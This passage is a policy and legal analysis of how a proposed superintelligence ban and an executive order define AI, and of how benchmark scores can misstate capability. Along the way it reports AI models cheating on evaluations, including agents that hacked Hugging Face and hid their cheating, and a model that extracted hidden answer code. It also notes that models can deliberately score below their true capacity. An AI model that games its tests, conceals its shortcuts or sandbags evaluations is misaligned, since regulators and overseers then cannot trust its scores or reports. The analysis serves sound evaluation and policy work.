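Current models probably qualify under the widest reading of the earlier wording. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated that by mid-2024 the best language models had overtaken a strong 13- or 14-year-old pupil in seven groups of abilities. That is enough if pupils count as humans and seven groups count as a broad range. Aguilera Briones found that the claim that AI already outperforms well-educated adults holds up under definitions based on task performance, and the earlier wording is one of these.

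On a stricter reading, a system must beat the best practitioners in most fields. To test this, a regulator would need data on how well those practitioners perform, which researchers mostly do not have. A model with no lasting memory might also fail in every field where the work builds on weeks of experience.

The sponsors evidently do not mean to ban today's chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* contrasts current chatbots with the theoretical systems usually called superintelligent. But the sponsors' intention gives a developer limited protection if the law's wording covers its model. Changing "match" to "exceeds" would protect the developer only until models improved a little further.

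### The disempowerment test

The second test does not compare a system with people or require it to have a broad range of abilities. It could cover a system that can only design pathogens, if that were enough to destroy humanity. It therefore fits the sponsors' main fear better than the first test does.

Evaluators also cannot run this test directly. They can compare a model with a human translator by giving both the same letter to translate, but they cannot let a model try to overthrow a government. The evidence would have to come from testing parts of the task, such as attacking a simulated power grid, persuading volunteers or evading monitoring, together with an argument that a system able to do the parts could do the whole. Experts could reasonably disagree about that argument even with the same test results.

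Whether a system has "sufficient capabilities" also depends on its circumstances. A model that could do little harm on an isolated computer may be dangerous with money, internet access and a thousand copies of itself. A human accomplice could supply whatever the system lacks. The sponsors' summaries do not specify how much help to assume. The earlier example of "undermining" the government is especially broad, because a system that writes persuasive false news stories arguably has that capability.

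### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

This phrase would stop developers from escaping the ban by leaving out one ability for customers to add later. It would also cover a model trained to refuse tasks it can do.

"Easily" is hard to interpret because it could refer to money, time, skill or compute. The phrase clearly applies to a change that a hobbyist can make in an afternoon for $50. A change that takes a team of specialists two months and $500,000 is easy for a large company but impossible for nearly everyone else.

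The phrase could also make a model illegal after its release. Suppose a company publishes a model's parameters in March, when no known method would bring it up to the human level. In October a university group discovers a cheap method. The model has not changed, but now anyone can easily modify it, and the company cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A drafter could limit the phrase to methods the developer knew or should have known about at the time of release.

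### Precursor characteristics

The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a provision Casar highlighted. Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

These capabilities are specific, so they are easier to test than either definition of superintelligence. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than without it. An evaluator can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the system. A legal rule would still need to specify who is in the groups and how large a difference counts.

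Deception is harder to define narrowly, because almost any language model can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, whether for a novel or a fraud. A ban on the capacity to deceive would cover all of these models, though the sponsors are presumably worried about systems that deceive people on their own initiative. OpenAI's agents did something of this sort in July, when they hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders cited the incident in announcing the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

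Self-modification also covers both major and minor changes. Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. An assistant that edits its own settings also modifies its functions, but few people would call that a step towards superintelligence.

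### The sponsors' case for a broad ban

Sanders and Casar argue that developers are building something they cannot predict or control. Their release cites models that get around restrictions to hack into computers, create viruses never seen before, and automate the research that produces better models. Sanders compares the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. He argues that it would be irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control.

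Casar adds that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some people in the AI industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

If the sponsors are right about the danger, they have a good reason for broad wording. A definition that is too broad would delay some useful products, but one that is too narrow might allow a disaster that no later amendment could undo. Precise rules also suit dangers that people already understand. If a legislature listed ten forbidden test results, the first dangerous system might produce none of them, and developers could design around the list.

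This reasoning is a better argument for strict licensing than for prison. If a regulator refuses a licence in a doubtful case, the company loses time and money but can apply again. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Fair notice

Under the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, courts will not enforce a federal criminal law that is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that lets prosecutors decide for themselves whom it covers. The bill's heavy penalties make this objection likely. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property.

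The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An engineer who works with enriched uranium knows what it is, and a laboratory can measure how enriched it is. But an engineer has no comparable way to determine whether a model exceeds human cognition if it is better than most lawyers at legal work but worse than most plumbers at plumbing.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests which parts of the bill are most at risk of being struck down. The Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court saw no such problem in laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

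By that reasoning, the first test has a reasonable chance of surviving, because it applies to a real model that experts can examine. Criminal law also uses many other terms that have no numerical threshold. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" is more vulnerable, because a jury would have to imagine versions of the model that nobody has built. The second test has a similar weakness, because a jury would have to imagine an attempt to disempower humanity and judge whether it would succeed.

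The sponsors have another defence, because the prison terms would apply, according to Tom's Guide, to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law "recklessly". Recklessness generally means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and courts have accepted that a requirement about the defendant's state of mind can make up for some vagueness. This requirement would protect a programmer who had no idea that a model was so capable, though it would do less for an executive who knows how the model scored on every test but has no way of knowing which scores are illegal.

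Official guidance could remove much of this uncertainty by naming the tests and the comparison group before anyone is prosecuted. The question is theoretical for now because the bill is still in committee and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (The White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

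The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), "except where otherwise provided by law", rather than a new test. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. The term therefore covers a spam filter in a government office, and it would also cover the most powerful system that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

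The order does not change the wording or scope of existing statutes, because a president can tell agencies which words to use in their own documents but only Congress can amend a statute. The order therefore applies only to "non-statutory documents", and agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order also places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Trump has gone further in his own statements, writing on Truth Social, his social media platform, on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

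The main practical risk is confusion, since a company bidding for a federal contract might find "Super Intelligence" in the invitation to bid, "artificial intelligence" in the statute behind it, and a third definition in its state's law. Mondaq warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

### The definition due in November

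The order could matter more in the longer run because it also calls for a new statutory definition. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one. His proposal must cover whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, which other statutes would need amending, and what further steps the president or the agencies should take.

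Arnold & Porter still described the proposal as forthcoming on 2 November, and nothing in the order requires its publication.

The definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, which refers to systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity" and do more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence". The last phrase hints at breadth. The other two don't work as a test because they also apply to much simpler tools, such as pocket calculators and cameras.

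Kratsios could keep the old definition and change only its name, which would leave the scope of federal law unchanged. If he replaced it with a narrower definition, every statute that now relies on the old one could stop covering simple systems such as spam filters. He could also keep both terms, using "artificial intelligence" for the whole field and "Super Intelligence" for its most capable systems. That would be the clearest arrangement, but it would require specifying a level of capability, which the present definition does not do, and it would be hard to reconcile with an order directing agencies to stop using the older term.

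Congress would have to pass any of these proposals before they changed the law. The wording available so far compares as follows:

| Text | Operative words | Human comparison | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" | None | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, first test (early summary) | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Humans, unspecified | None named |
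| The same test (release of 23 September) | "exceeds human cognitive performance" across "most domains" | Humans, unspecified | None named |
| The same bill, second test (release of 23 September) | "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" | None | None named |
| The same bill, precursor characteristics | "uplift" of weapons design, deceiving humans, self-modification | None | None named |
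| Executive Order 14434, current definition | Same as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | None | None |
| Executive Order 14434, definition to be proposed | Must reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section | Left to the proposal | Left to the proposal |

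## How a score can change while the model's capacity does not

A developer that sells a model wants it to score high. If a law attaches duties to models above a certain score, the same developer also has a reason to want a low score, or a narrow label such as "coding assistant" that keeps the model outside the definition. It may be able to get either without changing what the model can do. (A test that leaves out the ability legislators are worried about is a separate problem.)

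Almost all the public evidence concerns scores that are too high. Developers use good results to promote their models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported scores on its ARC-AGI puzzles when they documented new models in 2025. Developers have had little reason to seek low scores, which don't help promote a model, and the EU's thresholds still depend on compute. Drafters can therefore learn a good deal about inflated scores from leaderboards, but hardly anything about deflated ones.

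### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers can pass a test without having the ability being tested, just as a patient with poor eyesight can read out the bottom line of an optician's chart after memorising it. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on text and code from the public internet, where many benchmarks are also available.

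SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, is a well-documented case. Each problem comes from a real request to fix or improve one of 12 open-source programs. The model receives the request and the code from before the programmers changed it, and has to write its own change. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, all three could reproduce the programmers' original solution or the exact wording of the task. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the problem's reference number.

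That proves exposure, but not how much it raised the scores. OpenAI gives no overall estimate, though one of its figures suggests the possible size. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. In one of the 31 problems, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about this parameter from the program's release notes. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by lucky guesses, but a regulator could not tell which ones from the score.

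### Broken questions

Many of the hardest problems were hard because the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict. One problem's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name.
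- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that a good model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. A statute with a pass mark of 90 percent would mainly have covered models that had seen the answers or guessed what the tests required.

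OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

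Faulty tests can lower a score by rejecting correct solutions or raise it by accepting incomplete ones. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the 80.3 percent score came from broken tasks. The score alone does not show whether the model got those points through skill, memory, luck or a lenient test.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest as an auditor because it competes on both benchmarks with its own models. But the tasks it audited are public, so other researchers can check its examples.

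### Private and altered questions

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, gave private tests more weight in September 2026 "to prevent gaming". Since October, 60 percent of its main index has relied on private questions or questions whose answers it withholds.

Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 to 12 points in the new index. The new index added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three others, so the gap may have grown because the new tasks measure different abilities. It may also have grown because the developers of open-weight models had trained on the old public questions.

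Private questions have two weaknesses. Many developers run their models only on their own servers, so an evaluator has to send them the questions, which are then no longer fully secret. A regulator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over the parameters, which are usually its most valuable secret. Also, outsiders cannot check private questions for faults. OpenAI's engineers could find the broken tests because they could read them.

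In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of any audit, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. A regulator could publish most of this without releasing the questions. The second score would be particularly useful because if a model passed a legal threshold on the full set but failed on the cleaner subset, the regulator would know that the result needed a closer look.

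An evaluator can also change the numbers in a mathematics problem or the names in a program, so that a memorised answer no longer works. If the score falls sharply, the model probably relied on memory. But the change may also have made the questions harder, so the evaluator has to try both versions on people, or on models that have seen neither. Altered questions also don't help much if a developer has trained its model on thousands of similar problems. The model may then have a real skill, but a narrower one than its score suggests.

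### Choosing the best result

Selective reporting means running several tests and publishing only a favorable result. It can raise the reported score even if every test is fair, because all scores contain measurement error. Suppose a model's average score over many tests would be 50 percent, single results typically vary by 2 points either way, and the pass mark is 53. If scores follow a bell curve, the model has a 7 percent chance of passing in one attempt and a 50 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

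*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The study used about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

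The study found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A developer that published only the higher rating would have gained several places in both cases.

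*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena's operators, disputes much of this. They argue that the ratings of the identical copies differ by no more than chance would explain. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because selective reporting exploits chance differences.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. It calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new visitors vote. On a chess-style scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6 percent of contests.

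Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena points out that private testing helps developers find their best version. Choosing the best of 27 versions may therefore give the public a better model as well as an inflated score, and the rating alone does not separate the two effects.

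Counting versions can overstate the problem, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions may offer only as many chances of a lucky result as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen start from a published lead and calculate how many hidden versions would make chance a plausible explanation for it.

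Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on one public leaderboard and found statistical support for the higher-ranked model's lead in only three, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden versions. This is a problem for any law that depends on rank. The EU's upper tier, for example, covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones, and small differences near the top of a leaderboard are poor evidence of which models those are.

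Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. The site, now called Arena, has not fully adopted these recommendations. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, companies may still test several versions privately. If a company releases one of them, Arena treats that version's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If Arena publishes a rating before the model's release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

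New votes are a good remedy for Arena because visitors keep asking new questions. A fixed benchmark gets no new questions, and if it is public, a developer can run it privately as often as it likes. A regulator can avoid relying on the developer's choice of result by testing the released model itself and deciding in advance how many runs to make. This also prevents the developer from submitting only its lowest result. But the regulator's tests cannot undo any tuning of the model to the benchmark before release.

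Private testing also gives developers access to the questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. The experiment is still good evidence that training on one kind of question can raise a score much more than it raises general ability.

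### One model under two harnesses

A score can also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must discover by playing. The score reflects how efficiently the model solves them compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that they can keep using them.

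ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law covering models that scored at least 50 percent would cover Astra at every setting in OpenAI's harness but at only three of the six in the standard one. If the threshold were 75 percent, the harness alone would determine whether the law covered Astra.

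OpenAI had argued for its own settings two months earlier, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so it considers the higher figure closer to what customers get.

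The score a statute should use depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to regulate what people can do with a model, OpenAI's argument is good, even though the company benefits from it. If a model can plan an attack with its usual software, failing without that software doesn't make it safer. If the law is used to compare models from different developers, the standard harness is fairer, because otherwise the comparison includes each company's software. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each.

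Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 percent came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

The countermeasure is to fix the test conditions and publish them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, did this when it ran its own tests with SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware and software, and reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's published result for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. This makes it less likely that an unusual setup produced the score. It does not rule out faulty questions, because two careful laboratories will get the same score from the same faulty test.

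Fixed test conditions also go out of date. A harness that suits today's models may hold back next year's, as OpenAI says happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the regulator instead uses the best harness available at the time, a model could cross the threshold months after its release because someone wrote better software for it.

### Whether cheating counts as success

Even under fixed conditions, evaluators have to decide what counts as solving a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code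 that contained the expected answer.

| METR's treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a law applied to models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

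Whether cheating should count as failure again depends on the purpose of the law. If the legislature is worried about AI replacing programmers, it should, because an employer has no use for a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Under a law on cyberattacks, it would be odd to record a failure when a model breaks into the grading system, because the model has demonstrated part of the ability the law is about. The regulator could report such attempts separately and judge them as evidence of hacking skill.

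The rule would affect some developers far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a CAIS benchmark that measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. The rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest, to 78 percent for xAI's Grok. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These rates depend on both the tasks and the instructions. A CAIS researcher told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps. A statute would therefore need to specify the wording of the instructions as well as the rule for counting.

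Independent testers are more likely than a developer to publish awkward findings of this kind, but their independence has limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator working for a regulator would need the right to access the model and to report its findings.

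### Staying below a threshold

A developer may be able to avoid a legal duty without deceiving anyone, by designing its products so that each model falls outside the definition. The examples below are hypothetical.

**Removing a modality.** A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, including 4 points for visual processing and 6 for auditory processing. If a law covered models that scored at least 50 percent, a version of GPT-5 without visual and auditory processing would score no more than 47 percent and be exempt, even though it could still write, calculate and program as well as before.

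Lawmakers can avoid this problem by basing the threshold only on abilities that matter for the law's purpose, so that removing an unrelated ability doesn't change whether a model meets it. A law on cyberattacks, for example, need not count hearing. This works less well for a law on general-purpose models, because such a law is meant to measure breadth, and a model without sight or hearing is less broad.

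**Releasing separate models.** GPT-5 earned at least half marks in exactly five of the ten abilities on the same scale. Suppose a law covered any model that did so in at least five. The developer could move hearing into a separate speech model, leaving the main model with four. A product that sent each request to the right model would work much as before, but the law would cover neither model.

A regulator could respond by testing the models together, as customers use them. But a company may have good reasons to build specialised models, which can be cheaper to run, so the regulator cannot infer a motive from the design. The customer or another company, rather than the developer, may also combine the models. A law that places its duties on a model's developer would then have to specify who is responsible for the combination.

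A developer could try to avoid having a broad model classified as general-purpose by marketing it as a coding assistant. This works only if the law relies on the stated purpose. The EU definition refers to what a model is capable of, so a regulator can disregard the label and test the model on other work. The main limit is cost, since a regulator will pay for the tests only if it suspects the label is wrong.

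A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could shorten training by a tenth and stay under the EU's upper threshold, and the model would probably be almost as capable. If the law used a capability test instead, the company could check the model's score during training and stop one point below the pass mark.

The European Commission can already place a model in the upper tier even if it is below the compute threshold, which gives developers less reason to stop just short of it. But this also makes classification less certain for developers that weren't trying to avoid the upper tier. A regulator could also require further tests for any model whose test score was within the margin of error of the threshold. This would catch some models that fell short by chance, but developers could aim for a score just below that margin instead.

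All these arrangements are visible, and other fields of law deal with similar ones through anti-avoidance clauses. A regulator must also consider that AI models can score below their capacity, much as some diesel cars emitted less in tests than on the road. A low score therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, especially if independent testers or ordinary users have seen it do the same kind of work.

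## Benchmarks that miss the capacity a law targets

A test can classify a model wrongly even if nobody cheats. Several assumptions connect the score a regulator sees to the harm the legislature cares about, and the score can mislead if any of them is false.

### From the harm to the score

An invented law on attacks against public utilities illustrates the chain:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm the law should prevent | A city has no clean water for a week |
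| Capacity that could cause it | Breaking into the computers that control the pumps |
| Tasks that sample the capacity | 500 written questions about computer security |
| Score | 82 percent of answers correct |

The legislature first has to pick the right capacity to target. Attackers might find it easier to trick an employee into revealing a password than to break into a system. A persuasive model with little technical skill would then be dangerous too, and even a perfect test of hacking would miss it.

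The tasks must also require that capacity. A real attack can take days, and the attacker has to respond to what they find along the way, so a model may answer written questions well and still be unable to carry out an attack. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68 percent rely on exchanges of one message and one reply, and that 81 percent test only for risks that researchers had defined in advance.

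Finally, the score has to reflect the differences between answers that matter. Suppose one model gets 410 of the 500 questions right but none of the 50 hardest, while another gets 400 right, including all 50 of the hardest. With a pass mark of 81 percent, the law would cover only the first model, although the second would probably be more useful to an attacker. According to Yu and colleagues, 79 percent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the degrees they use.

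Improving one step does not fix a problem in another, so scoring the 500 answers more carefully would not help if written questions were the wrong tasks.

### What popular benchmarks cover

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps providers of models with systemic risk meet their duties under the AI Act. It requires them to assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

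In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many questions in popular benchmarks concern the abilities and tendencies behind these risks. They took 22 categories from the Code: 13 capabilities and nine propensities (what a model tends to do). They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies used. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

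Experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled all the questions, giving some several labels. The table shows the best-covered categories and some of the least covered.

| Category | Type | Questions |
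|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating (presenting false information as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing several modalities | Capability | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | Capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
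| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |

The popular benchmarks hardly test for any of the four risks. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under these risks, CBRN came to 1.7 percent, cyber offence to 0.8 percent and loss of control to 0.4 percent. Harmful manipulation came to 88.2 percent, but that figure adds up labels, so it can count a question more than once, and nearly all of it comes from hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, concern manipulation or deception itself.

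The choice of benchmarks explains some of these gaps. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of programming, which is relevant to both cyberattacks and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, although their survey lists it among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their counts cover only six public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from outside evaluators.

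The labels are also least certain for the rarest categories. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern CBRN capabilities, a sample of 597 probably contains none, so it could not show whether Gemini recognises them. Gemini also labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe for a set of expert exam questions. The main finding probably still holds because the gaps are so large. Even if the true number of CBRN questions were a hundred times higher, they would make up less than 1 percent of the total.

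More suitable public questions exist outside the most popular benchmarks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models on them. They warn that coverage is still uneven and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the best evidence for each risk.

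### When an average hides the gap

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that can carry out a cyberattack on a public utility. To save money, the regulator clears every model that averages at least 80 percent on a battery of safety tests, where a higher score is safer. One model gets these invented results:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding false statements | 92% |
| Avoiding biased answers | 90% |
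| Giving consistent answers | 84% |
| Refusing to help with crimes | 78% |
| Failing to complete simulated cyberattacks | Not tested |
| **Average of the four tests** | **86%** |

The regulator clears the model without learning whether it can shut down a waterworks. Adding a test of this ability might not change the outcome. If the model failed in 57 percent of the simulated attacks and succeeded in 43 percent, its average over five tests would be 80.2 percent and it would still pass.

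Even a large test battery can miss the capacity a law targets if few of its questions test it. A regulator who drew 1,000 questions at random from the collection in *Bench-2-CoP* would have an 85 percent chance of drawing none on offensive cyber capabilities. If the regulator used the whole collection, the 31 cyber questions could still change the overall score by at most 0.016 percentage points.

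An average can also hide dangerous answers within a single test. Emmerson and colleagues asked models each question in four reworded versions and one simulated work setting. They left the original wording out of the final score, in case models had memorised it. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each question, its safety score fell by 14 to 37 points.

Chance would produce some of that fall. A model that answers unsafely at random 10 percent of the time averages 90 percent safe answers, but it answers all five versions of a question safely only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A human reviewer also judged that only 83 percent of a sample of altered questions still tested for the original harm. Scoring a model by its worst answer may still be right for a law on misuse, since someone planning an attack can rephrase a request until the model helps.

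### Two reviews of benchmark quality

A benchmark can have many questions on the right subject and still have poor construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, investigated how researchers justify their claims about what a benchmark measures. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and recorded what each one claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers. They found that:

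- 78.2 percent defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks
- 53.4 percent presented evidence of construct validity
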